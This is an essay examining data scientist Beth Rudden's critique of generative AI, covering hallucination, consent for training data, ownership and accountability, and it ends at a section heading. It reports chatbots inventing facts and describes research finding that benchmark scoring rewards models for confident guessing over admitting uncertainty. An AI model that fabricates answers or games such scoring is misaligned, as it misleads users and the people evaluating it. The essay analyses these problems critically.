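# Beth Rudden's criticism of generative AI: hallucination, data consent and accountability

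## Who Beth Rudden is and what she objects to

Beth Rudden is a data scientist and software executive who runs Bast AI, which she founded in 2022 after about 25 years at IBM. The company sells what she calls explainable AI, software that answers questions from a chosen set of documents and shows which document each answer is based on. She is also a persistent critic of generative AI (AI that produces new text, images or other content), particularly the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. She argues that these programs produce fluent language without understanding it, that their makers trained them on data taken without consent, and that nobody is clearly accountable for their output.

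### Career, company and writing

Rudden studied Greek and Latin before she went into computing. Silicon Flatirons' speaker profile, *Beth Rudden*, lists a classics degree from Florida State and a master's in anthropology from the University of Denver. In *Explainable AI that is accessible for all humans*, an episode of Practical AI, a podcast for AI practitioners, she said she was an archaeologist in the late 1990s and spent some time in Italy. She connects this background directly to her later work. Latin students learn to reduce a word to its stem and track how its endings change its role in a sentence, and older language software did much the same to a text before analysing it. By her account, this set her apart from other data scientists, because she worked on meaning while many of her colleagues moved to statistical models that ran fast on graphics chips.

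At IBM, Rudden helped create a certification for data scientists. Candidates had to submit real projects, showing how they turned a business problem into a testable hypothesis and, at the higher levels, how they put a model into production. In 2018, the company made her chief data officer of its $34 billion managed services division and asked her for a data governance standard. In *Moving From Adoption to Adaptation for Explainable AI*, her column for Enterprise AI World, she recalls that she looked instead for employees who already felt uneasy about opaque models going out under their names, and gave them speakers, working sessions and a busy Slack channel. The group grew into a centre for trustworthy AI that is, by her own account, the largest anywhere. One of its exercises used ticket class to predict who would survive the *Titanic*, to show how the predictions reproduced the social bias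 of 1912.

She named Bast AI after the Egyptian cat goddess and calls its products CATs, for "conversational AI technology", to set them apart from bots. Among its first users were military medics in war zones, who needed their protocols on a device with no internet connection. In a later podcast interview, The Human Layer's *Beyond AI's Blackbox*, she says many of the medics turned out to know the procedures already. What they wanted was how to load a stretcher into one model of helicopter as against another. The firm looks small from outside: a start-up database, VCBacked's *Bast AI*, places it in Denver and records a single round of funding, a $250,000 Colorado state grant in May 2024, though databases of this kind can miss private money. A more recent profile, WeAreDevelopers' *Beth Rudden*, describes its business as traceable healthcare AI. (That profile credits her with over thirty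 patents; others give more than fifty.)

Rudden wrote the book *AI for the Rest of Us* with Phaedra Boinodiris, who leads IBM Consulting's work on trustworthy AI. In a March 2025 article with the same title, they wrote that they had released the book two years earlier, which puts it in 2023. Sairam Sundaresan's illustrated introduction, also called *AI for the Rest of Us*, is a different book. The bookseller's description of their book (listed under Boinodiris) begins with a definition Rudden has repeated for years, that data is "an artifact of human experience", and concludes that people of every role and skill should help build AI.

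She also writes for the trade publication Enterprise AI World and chairs the programme of its annual conference in Washington. The publication's author page for her, *Beth Rudden*, lists six articles, on subjects from the economics of software adoption to people who use ChatGPT as a therapist. The most relevant here is *The Explainable AI Imperative*, in which she sets out her case against current language models at length.

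### How a language model produces text

Her criticisms depend on how these programs work, and one of her own examples, a toy shop, is enough to show it.

A large language model is a program trained on a large body of text to predict what comes next. If a customer types "The maker of the red wooden train is", the program splits the text into words and fragments of words, then uses a very large set of numbers fixed by training to compute a probability for every possible next fragment. It might give 30% to one famous toymaker, 20% to another, and 1% to the small workshop that really makes the train. The program picks one, usually among the most likely, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation on the longer text. A paragraph takes a hundred or more of these rounds.

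That loop never checks the shop's stock list. The answer may still be right, because the training text contained many true sentences and the most likely continuation is often true. But if the customer asks about a toy the shop has never sold, the same procedure produces an equally fluent answer. A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact.

An ontology is a formal map of the things in a subject area and how they relate to each other. For the shop, it might record that each toy has a maker and suits an age group, but it need not list particular toys. A knowledge graph stores facts about particular things as linked items, and is often organised by an ontology. In the shop's graph, "red wooden train" would have a link marked "made by" to the workshop and another marked "suits" to "three and over". A program answers questions by following these links. If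 there is no entry for a tin robot, the program finds nothing and can tell the customer that the shop does not stock one. Rudden said on Practical AI that one of her CATs would report that the toy was not in the shop, while ChatGPT would describe a toy that does not exist. She added that GPT, the model behind ChatGPT, had given her the analogy.

The writer Charley Johnson points out in *Your data isn't exhaust. It's a belonging*, an account of a conversation with Rudden, that executives and front-line staff in the same organisation would draw different maps, so choosing one as the standard is a political act. Rudden prefers to have many maps. She told the analyst Daniel Rasmus (2026), in *Beth Rudden, CEO & Chair of Bast.ai, on Ontology-Driven, Agentic AI*, that a clinical pharmacology team and a billing team should each have a map fitted to its own problems. That seems right but incomplete,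 because the two teams' concepts overlap, as she says herself, and somebody still has to decide which map to use when they conflict.

Retrieval is a different way of getting facts into an answer, and it works with or without an ontology. The software searches a chosen collection, here perhaps the shop's catalogue, for passages that match the customer's question, and adds the best ones to the text that goes to the model. The model still predicts what comes next, but with the catalogue entry in that text, the workshop's name changes from an unlikely continuation to the obvious one. Retrieval also provides a passage to check the answer against, which is missing when a model answers from its training alone.

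This can fail if the model gives an answer that the passage does not support, or if the search fetches the wrong passage. Rudden focuses on the second problem. The usual search methods look for passages close in meaning to the question, but as she told Rasmus, "semantic closeness isn't logical relevance". A question about whether the red train is safe for a two-year-old could easily bring up the safety notice for another train. She therefore prefers to build on an ontology, which Bast AI's system uses to work out what a question is about before it answers.

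Her toy-shop comparison is a little out of date. *Beth Rudden*, the listing on the podcast network Changelog, dates the interview to 28 March 2023, when ChatGPT ordinarily answered from the trained model alone. Chatbots now often search the web before they reply, so the choice is less often between a model with sources and one without.

### The criticisms and their remedies

Her case comes down to three complaints, each with a remedy.

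1. Language models generate text from the patterns of language, without understanding it, and so they can state falsehoods as fluently as facts. She would have systems draw on curated sources and let the user trace every answer back to the source behind it.
2. AI companies trained their models on data that people never agreed to give them. She wants data used only with consent, and owned by the people who produce it, who would decide what happens to it and could be paid.
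3. When an AI system gives a harmful or mistaken answer, it is often unclear who has to justify it. She wants organisations to be able to produce the basis for any output, and to put named people in charge who have the authority to match their responsibility.

These objections are all about provenance, the record of where a piece of data came from and what was done to it. With that record, a reader can check an answer, a company can find the people whose permission it needs, and a court can reconstruct what happened. In Enterprise AI World, Rudden presents the lack of provenance as one missing piece of engineering, and lists tracking sources, respecting intellectual property and being able to audit a system as parts of the same job.

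The three remedies are partly separable. A hospital could run a system that cites a page for every answer but uses a language model trained on text without its authors' consent. A company could license all of its training data and still have nobody accountable when a patient is harmed. Provenance helps with all three problems, but consent also requires an agreement with the people concerned, and accountability requires someone who faces consequences.

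Rudden's first complaint also includes a philosophical claim that she could drop without much loss. On Practical AI she called the model a "stochastic parrot", a phrase critics already used, and said it has no consciousness and does not understand what people type. People have long disputed whether programs trained this way understand anything. Her practical complaint is only that fluent output may have no source behind it, and the toy shop example shows this whether or not the model understands anything.

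Rudden's emphasis has shifted since 2023, when she talked mostly about invented answers and whether people could trust a system whose data they knew nothing about. By August 2026, in *AI Deployment That Survives the Next Decade*, she was writing about discovery orders and wrongful-death suits, and warning hospitals, banks and universities that they would have to show the basis for "a specific decision affecting a specific person". According to Johnson, she now prefers to call data a "belonging".

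### What she does not object to

Rudden does not oppose generative AI. Asked on Practical AI how people outside the field should approach ChatGPT, she said "go out and use it, and use it as much as possible", partly because using it exposes its limits. She told listeners to ask it about themselves and about things they already knew, or to request marketing copy for blue tomatoes that grow on trees, which it would write. She said authors who asked it about themselves were finding that it got the number of their books wrong.

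Rudden had many uses for generative AI herself. It had helped her find an analogy to explain reciprocals to her daughter, and it could produce a dinner recipe from chicken and broccoli. At a workshop for Maryville University, she had ChatGPT list fifty things a teacher does all day and fifty things a student does. Then 138 people spent fifteen minutes on a shared online whiteboard, deciding which tasks to drop, reduce or expand and which new ones to invent. She encouraged people who cannot program to have it write code, on the grounds that code either works or doesn't. Otherwise, she advised using it only for fiction and creative work.

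Rudden wanted generative models to be a utility that everybody uses, "sort of like a dictionary" or a thesaurus, but cautioned against creating more of them, partly because of the computing power they require. The comparison also shows the use she has in mind for them, since people consult a thesaurus for wording and don't cite it as evidence that something happened.

In The Human Layer interview, Rudden says of AI, "I use it every single day", and describes how she records her keynote talks, edits them from the transcripts and turns them into blog posts that credit the people whose stories she told. She also describes giving a model a photograph of her bookshelf and asking it to choose authors for roles such as builder or architect. It could read the spines, but she thought it chose all the wrong books, leaving out both Shakespeare and her own. She concludes that machines are good at detecting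 patterns and people are good at knowing which patterns matter. She doesn't object to enormous computing power when scientists use it to study protein folding or search for new galaxies.

This enthusiasm is in some tension with her second complaint. In 2023 she said that Bast AI used GPT models to generate the wording around the facts its own system supplied, and in the same conversation she said that such models had learned from data "harvested without people's consent". Choosing good sources for the answers does not change how somebody else trained the model that phrases them. Her product, as she described it then, therefore depended on the practice she objects to, though for less than a plain chatbot does.

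### Her commercial interest

Rudden's company, Bast AI, sells a remedy for much of what she criticises. She was open about this on Practical AI, where she answered a question about widening access to AI with "shameless plug - I'm looking for funding and investment". Much of her public work is tied to this commercial interest. She tells corporate buyers to ask vendors whether an answer can be traced to a specific piece of source content, which Bast AI is designed to make possible. The company is one of the sponsors of And We Feel Fine, a podcast she co-hosts. She is also a trustee of Maryville, which she and Boinodiris present as a Bast AI success story.

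This gives her a motive to overstate both the problem and how completely her software solves it. It doesn't make her arguments wrong, and anyone can check whether chatbots invent facts or whether companies asked permission for their training data. She was also working on trustworthy AI at IBM four years before she had a company to promote, though the fullest account of that period is hers. Her commercial interest is a strong reason for caution about her claims for her own software. She told The Human Layer that it has "no hallucinations". When Rasmus asked what explained a 70% cut in computing and eight weeks to get a system into production, she said the product needs less computing because an explicit ontology lets it send the model less text. She attributed the eight weeks to the time a client's own experts need to work out and structure their problem. She offered no measurement for either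 figure that an outsider could repeat.

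## Hallucination, and answers traced to a source

Rudden thinks chatbots invent things because they do not understand language. On The Human Layer, where she explains this most fully, she says AI companies trained their models on huge amounts of text stripped of its context. Statistical brute force extracted syntax, the rules for putting words together, but not meaning. She calls understanding "a labor, not an act", and says a program can do that work only if it has some map of the subject to "understand against". In her view, a model trained on bare text has no such map, so it writes whatever fits the rules of the language, true or not. On Practical AI she called these models cheese graters because they shred text and then glue it back together.

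### Do models learn only syntax?

The models learn more than "syntax". They represent words as embeddings, long lists of numbers that reflect which other words each word tends to appear with, so "train" is closer to "tram" than to "treaty". A University of Virginia article, *What Large Language Models Know*, describes embeddings as "vector-based representations of linguistic meaning". The models' abilities also count against her view. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) lists computer-checked progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, among recent results that people reached with AI's help. Even if a program does this without understanding anything, we can't infer much from that about what it will get wrong.

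The claim about context holds up better, if "context" means where a sentence came from. Training does use the surrounding words, but the model doesn't reliably retain who wrote a sentence, when, or whether they were joking. The information architect Jessica Talisman makes this complaint without relying on a theory of understanding, writing in *Where Provenance Ends, Knowledge Decays* that language models "strip provenance from knowledge" by design.

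A small example is awkward for Rudden's argument about the map. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a paper mostly by OpenAI researchers, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK. Over ten trials it answered 2 or 3. One difficulty is that a model receives text as fragments such as "SEE" rather than as separate letters. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly found one D. This fits Rudden's idea that getting something right takes work, but the model did that work itself, without being given an ontology of the alphabet.

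In the show notes to DataStax's *Redefining AI Ethics*, a podcast interview, Rudden predicts a shift from statistical AI to the more semantic kind she favors: "Instead of quantity, we're going to have quality." She was partly right, since chatbots now look things up far more than they did, but the strongest systems are still large language models.

### What causes hallucination

Even if models understand nothing, that may not be why they hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues find two main causes, and neither depends on whether the model understands.

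The first operates even when the training text contains no errors at all. Suppose someone hands a model a pile of plausible sentences, half of them true and half false, and asks it to sort them. Writing only true sentences is harder than sorting, because a writer has to steer clear of every false sentence it might have produced. Kalai and colleagues turn this into an inequality for a base model, meaning one that has had only its initial training on text:

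error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate when sorting − two correction terms

If the model would missort 10% of the sentences, at least roughly 20% of what it writes will be wrong. This figure is rough because it leaves out two corrections. The first is the ratio of valid answers to wrong ones, which is tiny for a birthday because one date is right and 364 are wrong. The second is how far the model's probabilities differ from the frequencies in its training text, which ordinary training pushes towards zero.

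Birthdays are hard for a language model to get right because they follow no pattern it could learn. Einstein's birthday appears in many places, but an obscure person's might appear only once, in an obituary. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the theory predicts that a base model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

This weakens Rudden's suggestion that developers should have trained on the Library of Congress instead of Reddit. Cleaner text would remove some of the falsehoods that models copy, which Kalai and colleagues also list as a cause of hallucination, but it would not stop a model from making up a birthday.

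The second cause comes later, when developers train the model further, partly to stop it stating falsehoods. Most tests of AI models give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that guesses when unsure will therefore outscore an equally good model that answers "I don't know". Of ten popular tests that the paper examines, nine give no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gives partial credit.

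The proposed fix is to state a confidence threshold in the question and set the penalty for errors accordingly. At a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points. A model with 80% confidence would then lose a point on average by answering, so it should decline.

A student may understand an exam question perfectly well and still make up an answer, so understanding doesn't prevent invention. Kalai and colleagues show that hallucination is avoidable with the example of a question-and-answer database that returns "I don't know" whenever it has no entry. Such a database has no understanding, so a system can avoid invention without it. Rudden could accept this, since the database is fairly close to what she sells.

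Some errors look like the failure she describes. In February 2025 Google's AI Overview, the summary that appears above search results, cited an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers as fact. A person who understood that the story was a joke would not have cited it that way. *New sources of inaccuracy?* (Shao, 2025) opens with this case and traces hallucination to weaknesses in the training data, the training itself and the checks on output.

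Researchers disagree about whether the problem is permanent. Shao calls hallucinations "structurally inevitable" and expects them to persist as long as models work by predicting the next word. The OpenAI paper's analysis doesn't rely on next-word prediction, and a co-author said in a talk, also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, that later training could in principle bring the rate down to zero. The mathematics favours the OpenAI side on whether zero is possible in principle, but no general chatbot had reached it when the paper came out. OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement of the paper, *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), that "ChatGPT also hallucinates". OpenAI also has products to sell, and a theory that blames the whole field's scoring habits is convenient for it.

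### Missing toys and blue tomatoes

Rudden's toy shop and blue tomato examples illustrate different points. The toy shop example shows a hallucination, because the customer asks ChatGPT for a fact about a missing toy and it invents an answer.

The blue tomatoes example is different because the claim that they exist and grow on trees came from the request for marketing copy. A human copywriter with the same brief might write the same advertisement. The model followed an instruction to write something fanciful, and Kalai and colleagues explicitly exempt requested fiction from the falsehoods that training should remove. To test the model's factual accuracy, one would have to ask it whether tomatoes grow on trees.

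The example does show that fluent copy is no evidence that the product exists, which is probably all she meant by it. A customer who asks "How much is your tin robot?" presents a different case, because the customer assumes the shop has one. A model that answers as if it does is treating a mistaken question as a creative brief. Kelly and colleagues included false-premise questions like this among the everyday failures they used to develop their exam.

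### What the other 3% looks like

If a system is 97% accurate, Rudden asked on Practical AI, "what does 3% look like?" She also asked whether it would give the same answer every time, and said that if not, "it's not science."

Three years later, Kelly and colleagues at Google measured something close to this. They wrote 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many of the mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them, arranged them in families of four close variants, and tested 18 models on them. The best five got 96% to 98% right on a single try. When a model had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and across the variants, the same five averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. When one success in several tries was enough, all five scored 100%, so they were able to solve these problems but sometimes didn't.

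Some of that drop is arithmetic. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors fall at random, it gets four answers in a row right only about 89% of the time. The problem is just as large for a business that runs the same task all day.

The resemblance to Rudden's 97% is a coincidence, and the exam doesn't measure how often a chatbot will misstate a fact about a drug. It included only questions that at least one model on a test panel had already failed, and visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. The OpenAI paper gives a single example that is closer to factual error. DeepSeek-V3 was asked for Adam Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew, and in three attempts it gave three different wrong dates.

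Errors can follow a pattern even when they don't repeat exactly. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a study of visual reasoning, classified 8,573 failures from 24 models by cause. On tasks that five or more models failed, a median of 80% of the failing models failed for the same reason. The study compared different models, whereas Rudden was asking about one system run repeatedly. Still, it suggests that someone who studies the 3% can learn where to expect errors.

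Her verdict, "it's not science", is too strict. Scientists often use instruments with random error, and deal with it by measuring how large it is. Consistency also doesn't make an answer right. If a stored answer contains the wrong dose, every patient gets the wrong dose. But once somebody finds a repeatable error, they can correct it permanently.

### How Bast AI answers a question

Rudden went through her alternative on Practical AI, using a book as the example. This was in 2023, so details may have changed.

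1. The software reads the book and extracts its entities, meaning the people, organisations and things in it. A person may supervise this step or leave it to run alone.
2. It places each entity in a hierarchy of concepts and attaches the page and paragraph that mentioned it.
3. When a question arrives, it breaks the question down and matches it to those entities. If nothing matches, it sends the question on to "a couple of various different places" that the company had to build.
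4. For an easy question, it fetches an answer that it has already stored in a search engine. For others, it can put the relevant entities into a prompt and have a generative model phrase the reply.

She said that about fifty models, depending on how they are counted, score the possibilities along the way. Generative models are also used in advance to produce the many ways people might ask the same thing. IT staff used to have to think up a hundred variations of each question themselves. The company stores the variations and, in her words, "eventually, you're done". She said that because so much of the work is then looking things up, the system could run on something like the first iPhone.

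One of the hosts asked Rudden how her system would handle a question about *The Cuckoo's Egg*, in which the astronomer Cliff Stoll describes tracking a hacker through the computers at Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory. The host was reading the book and had forgotten whether Stoll contacted the CIA or the NSA. Rudden replied that the ontology would list Cliff as a character, and that the system would fetch the stored answer: "we know with 100% certainty that it was the CIA." A moment later, as she described how the system might generate a reply in Cliff's voice, she gave an example in which the output stated that Cliff "was part of the CIA".

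In the book, Stoll contacts both agencies and works for neither. Rudden had not loaded the book and was improvising to explain a process, so her slip is not evidence of how accurate the software is, but it does show what the software would have to get right. The question offers two options and the correct answer is both, so a system that stops at one match will be wrong and can still cite a genuine page. Extraction can also produce mistakes like the remark about Cliff's employer, because "Cliff" and "CIA" appear together in the text and the program has to work out whether he called the agency or worked for it.

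### "We have no hallucinations"

Rudden told The Human Layer that "we never go off script and we have no hallucinations". In the same sentence she said the system can also use its "probabilistic" side to offer an analogy or explain something to a five-year-old. Her claim of no hallucinations needs to be assessed separately for scripted and probabilistic answers.

A program that only copies out stored passages cannot, almost by definition, invent one, but it can answer only the questions that somebody has prepared for. Kalai and colleagues cite theoretical work on this trade-off, which found that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data will either produce some invalid output or fail to produce the full range of valid answers.

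A system that never hallucinates can still make other kinds of errors. The source may be wrong, as in the bee example, and a faithful quotation then repeats the mistake. The extraction step may record the wrong relationship, or the matching step may pick a passage that answers a slightly different question. A page reference helps with these last two errors, because a reader who opens the page can see the problem. It helps less with a bad source, since the page will match the system's answer.

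Gaps in coverage are harder to judge because their effect depends on what the software does with questions it can't match. If it replies that it has no entry, it behaves like the database in the OpenAI paper, but if it passes the question to a general language model, the user faces the same risk of hallucination as with an ordinary chatbot.

The guarantee no longer holds once a model phrases the reply. Furze (2026), in *What are AI hallucinations?*, argues that a model gets things right and wrong by the same process, and that "no amount of better sources changes what the process fundamentally is". Furze is right about the process, but the argument gives little indication of how often it goes wrong. Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which retrieval reduced hallucinations. They also warn that the usual scoring still rewards a guess when a search finds nothing conclusive, and that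 a search won't help a model that miscalculates or contradicts the text it was given. Shao adds that retrieved sources may conflict or have been deliberately poisoned.

How often a chatbot hallucinates also depends on the subject. Shao cites a 2025 finding that ChatGPT fabricated only 0.6% of its academic references on scientific topics with broad agreement, well below earlier estimates, though Shao treats this as anecdotal. Rudden recommends narrow, settled subjects, and ordinary chatbots may also do best on them.

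Tracing answers to a source protects least against bad analogies. A page in the source can support the statement that an artery carries blood away from the heart, but no page supports a comparison with a garden hose that the model has just generated. A bad comparison can mislead a five-year-old, or a patient, even if it contains no false facts about arteries.

Her work with military medics applies this idea most strictly. Medics learn their protocols word for word, so she set the rule "no variation, no hallucination" and had the device show a picture of the protocol page. A promotional profile by Nishkam, in *Expert Interview*, gives the example of a pararescue medic who asks about abdominal trauma and gets the exact procedure. The design seems right for that job. Because the medic sees the original page, the main remaining risks are that the device shows the wrong page or an outdated one.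 An outdated page is a real possibility, since the device works offline until its user returns to base and loads new material. The medics' questions about loading stretchers exposed a different weakness, since a system that quoted its protocols perfectly could still have been little help in answering them.

There appears to be no public, independent test of Bast AI, and no published error rate for the medics' tool or its deployment at Craig Hospital, a rehabilitation hospital in Colorado. A useful test would count wrong pages and unanswered questions as well as invented answers, and would score replies phrased by a model separately from those copied out by the software.

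## Training data taken without consent, and who should own it

At first, Rudden objected to the lack of consent because she doubted the quality of the data. In 2023, she told Practical AI that developers had harvested their training data without asking, and called this "the big problem" with pre-trained models. She reasoned that people who never agreed to share something may not have been truthful. She joked that for ten years she had thought it was her job to lie to search engines, and asked, "So how good is that data?"

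By the time she spoke to The Human Layer, she was more interested in which data developers had chosen. They could have used the Library of Congress, she said, or open data on adverse childhood experiences, but they chose Reddit and "large swaths of OnlyFans", a subscription site best known for pornography. A program needs a lot of help to use a library's classifications, and she said providing it was "very hard versus just sucking in a bunch of data". In her Enterprise AI World column on curation, she gives much the same explanation and says the developers weren't careless. The column covers provenance and licensing at some length but never mentions consent.

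### What developers used

Reddit mattered at first mainly as a filter for choosing web pages. For GPT-2, in 2019, OpenAI collected pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts scoring at least three points, and it used a larger version of that collection for GPT-3. Reddit's users were in effect doing a crude kind of curation. Reddit has since sold AI companies access to the posts themselves.

Meta gave a full breakdown of the training data for Llama 1, released in 2023. About 82% of the text came from Common Crawl, a non-profit's archive of web pages, and the rest from GitHub, Wikipedia, books, scientific papers and the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. OnlyFans is not on the list. Most of the site's content is behind a paywall that an ordinary web crawler can't pass, so the training data seems unlikely to include "large swaths" of it, although a crawl could pick up public pages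 or copies that people posted elsewhere.

Developers also wanted the kind of text Rudden would have had them use. Some of Llama 1's books came from Books3, a pirated collection. Anthropic downloaded millions of pirated books, and later bought and scanned millions of printed ones. These books are library-quality text, and the pirated ones are also the clearest case of taking without permission. So her complaints about quality and consent often apply to different parts of the training data, and switching from Reddit to books could easily have made the consent problem worse.

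Her claim is much harder to check for newer models. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, scored the public documentation of 41 models, or groups of related models, against 24 criteria, and the average was 8.90. The average was 5.19 for the 27 whose developers had released the trained model but little of what went into it. Developers disclosed how much data they used for 23 of those 27, but adequately explained how they got it for only five. Out of a possible 7, Llama's score for explaining how Meta acquired its data fell from 2 to 1 to 0 over three versions. A zero means that the documentation gives too little information, which is not evidence of wrongdoing. The audit also leaves out closed models such as those behind ChatGPT. Still, an outsider can learn less about where Llama 3.1's text came from than about where Llama 1's did, which is good support for Rudden's complaint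 about provenance.

Rudden has looked inside Llama. She told The Human Layer that it leaned towards contractions, and that somebody had chosen this to make it seem more human. She may be right, but contractions are common in informal writing, so the model could have learned to use them from such writing without anyone choosing it. Nobody can tell which explanation is correct from access to the trained model alone.

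### Five questions about one post

Suppose somebody writes on Reddit that a blood-pressure tablet made them dizzy. Provenance is the record of who wrote the post, where and when. Consent is the writer's agreement to a particular use, such as training a chatbot. A company has legal permission if a licence or the law lets it use the post, whether or not the writer agreed. The owner is whoever holds the rights to the post and can sell them. The post is accurate if the tablet did cause the dizziness.

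Under Reddit's terms, users keep whatever ownership they have in their posts, but by posting they grant Reddit a licence broad enough for it to sell access to others. The buyer therefore has legal permission to use posts that have good provenance and still belong to their writers, even though nobody asked the writers about training or paid them.

Rudden also tells a story about her daughter's medical record. The girl needed a doctor to certify that she was fit for a school activity, so Rudden took her to a walk-in clinic and made her fill in the form herself. The doctor read it and said that she had generalised anxiety and a broken knee. The girl explained that she had anxiety "generally" and that her knee hurt. According to Rudden, the record now shows both conditions.

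Rudden introduced this as an example of what happens "when you take data without consent", but the girl supplied the information for a purpose she knew about. Its provenance was also clear, since she was in the room. The error came when someone turned her words into medical terms. Owning the record wouldn't have prevented that, but keeping her original wording beside the diagnosis and having an easy way to correct the record would have helped. The story strongly supports Rudden's broader argument about context but hardly supports her argument about consent.

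She gives a better example in her podcast, And We Feel Fine. A colleague wanted to count the women among data scientists by uploading LinkedIn photographs and using a model to predict each person's gender. Rudden suggested asking people how they identify instead, which would give better data and require much less of it. Consent improves accuracy here because the people in the photographs know the answer. The survey would still have errors of its own, since people who reply may differ from those who don't. Most of what a language model learns isn't like this. For example, whether a tablet causes dizziness doesn't depend on whether the person who wrote about it agreed to share the post.

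### What the law requires

American courts have mostly asked whether the copying was fair, rather than whether the writer agreed to it. In June 2025, two federal judges in California ruled on chatbot training. In a case against Anthropic, Judge William Alsup held that training on books was fair use but keeping a library of pirated copies was not. The company then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book. In a case against Meta, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for the company because the plaintiffs had offered too little evidence of harm to the market for their books. He added that training on protected work without permission would be illegal in many circumstances. Neither ruling binds other courts. Copyright also covers only an author's wording, so it does not protect a patient whose illness someone else describes in a post.

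In the European Union, companies may generally mine text that they can lawfully access unless the rights holder has opted out. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has also required developers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, naming the main datasets and the websites they scraped most heavily. Developers of models released before then have until August 2027 to comply. These summaries could settle the argument about Reddit and OnlyFans, but people couldn't use them to find out whether their own posts were in the data.

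### Models trained on openly licensed text

Rudden's preferred alternative now exists. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) assembled *The Common Pile v0.1*, eight terabytes of text that is either in the public domain or licensed for anyone to use, change and share for any purpose. Its 30 sources include digitised books from the Library of Congress, research papers, patents, court decisions and transcripts of more than a million YouTube videos.

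Much of the team's work was checking licences, because people often repost copyrighted material under a licence they have no right to give. The team searched the web for pages with a Creative Commons marker, but many of the matches were false because the marker might cover only a single photograph. They checked the 1,000 largest sites by hand and kept only those where the licence covered everything.

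They then trained two models, both called Comma, each with seven billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Both performed about as well as the Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of that size, which Meta had trained on unlicensed text with a similar amount of computing. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) describes a smaller model, TinyComma 1.8B, trained on the same collection and then, in a final stage, on a mixture containing 70% text from Wikipedia and its sister projects. On standard language tests, it scored higher than other open models of its size but lower than Comma and the models the paper calls "risky".

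So developers can train a respectable small model without taking unlicensed text, but it is much less clear whether they could train a leading one. Comma matched models from 2023 and is far behind the best models of 2026. Its longer training run used two trillion tokens (words and fragments of words), whereas Meta used about 15 trillion for Llama 3.

A licence isn't personal consent, either. Kandpal and colleagues acknowledge that people who chose an open licence may not have considered that their work could train language models. Their collection includes chat logs from the makers of the Ubuntu operating system going back to 2004, years before ChatGPT existed. It also includes court decisions, which are in the public domain, but the people whose divorces and injuries they describe didn't choose to publish them. Rudden's suggestion of using open data on adverse childhood experiences raises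 the same problem. People who answer a survey about abuse have agreed to the survey, but not necessarily to having their answers train a chatbot.

Asking everyone individually for consent would be very hard. Rudden told The Human Layer that a model representing humanity would need about two billion people to produce or curate its data, with their consent. That is far more than statistics requires, since a few thousand well-chosen people can represent a large population quite accurately. The figure makes more sense as a demand that people take part in decisions about their own data, but no developer could hold two billion meaningful conversations, so in practice people would click "agree". Connected by Data's *We can change how we talk about data* warns that individual consent can disempower people, and asks when it is informed and when people have a real choice.

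Rudden could fairly reply that a company that can't ask permission should use less data. Kandpal and colleagues note that the number of websites blocking AI crawlers rose sharply in mid-2023, so many people would probably have refused permission.

### Belongings, ownership and payment

For years Rudden called data an artifact of human experience. According to Johnson, Rudden changed her mind while visiting a museum in Vancouver, where a curator explained that the museum regards the Indigenous objects in its care as belongings. Johnson writes that, in Rudden's view, a collector can extract, catalogue and own an artifact, but a belonging requires consent and a continuing relationship with the community it came from.

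A continuing relationship lets people change their minds. Cybernetic Forests' *Context, Consent, and Control* similarly distinguishes informing people how others will use their data from letting them refuse particular uses. Refusal is difficult once a language model has been trained, because training adjusts billions of numbers slightly in response to each piece of text, and deleting a text from the collection afterwards doesn't change them. The dependable remedy is to train the model again without that text. If a system looks up its answers in stored documents, its operator can delete a document and the next answer won't draw on it. Rudden's own design keeps sources outside the model, so it suits the idea of data as belongings rather well.

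The idea fits less well with her other proposal, that people should own their data and choose whether to sell it, because Indigenous claims over data are often collective. *AI Reflections* (2025), from Indigenous Initiatives at the University of British Columbia, defines Indigenous data to include all data about Indigenous peoples, from them, or collected on their territories. If a story belongs to a community in this sense, one member can't decide alone to license it to an AI company.

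Paying people for training data has practical difficulties too. *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (2025) estimates that paying people for the work of producing a model's training data would cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as training the model. This could be taken to prove that paying them is impossible, or to show how much the companies got for free. But each person's share at market prices might be tiny. In 2024, Google reportedly agreed to pay Reddit about $60 million a year for its data. Reddit had about 73 million daily users at the time, so if it had given them all the money, each would have received less than a dollar a year.

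A developer can pay a flat fee to include a text in the training data without knowing what the model does with it. Paying writers each time their work contributes to an answer would require tracing the answer back to particular training texts, and Kandpal and colleagues describe this tracing as an active area of research. A system that retrieves documents could count each use of a text much more easily.

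A more basic objection is that ownership may be the wrong protection. Renieris, Naik and Penn (2020), in *You Really Don't Want to Sell Your Data*, argue that without underlying legal rights, data ownership will weaken the control of the people who need it most. An owner can sell, and somebody short of money has more reason to sell and less power over the terms. Bambauer, in *How to Get the Property Out of Privacy Law*, contrasts ownership with managing risk, and observes that Europeans' health and safety are fundamental rights that the law protects from accidents by managing risk. For example, a rule against using a patient's questions to set her insurance premium would protect her whether or not she owned the questions.

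Molly White complains in *We need to talk about digital ownership* that "ownership" means different things to different people. Rudden uses it to cover control, credit and payment, though a person can have one without the others. Reddit's users own what they post but get little control, credit or payment.

Collective bargaining would help with some of this. Societies license songwriters' work in bulk and divide the fees, so songwriters don't have to negotiate with every radio station. The authors who sued Anthropic won about $3,000 a book by acting as a class, and few of them could have afforded to sue alone. Organisations like these seem a more promising way to give contributors a real say and meaningful money than having two billion individual owners.

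### Library models and the Māori example

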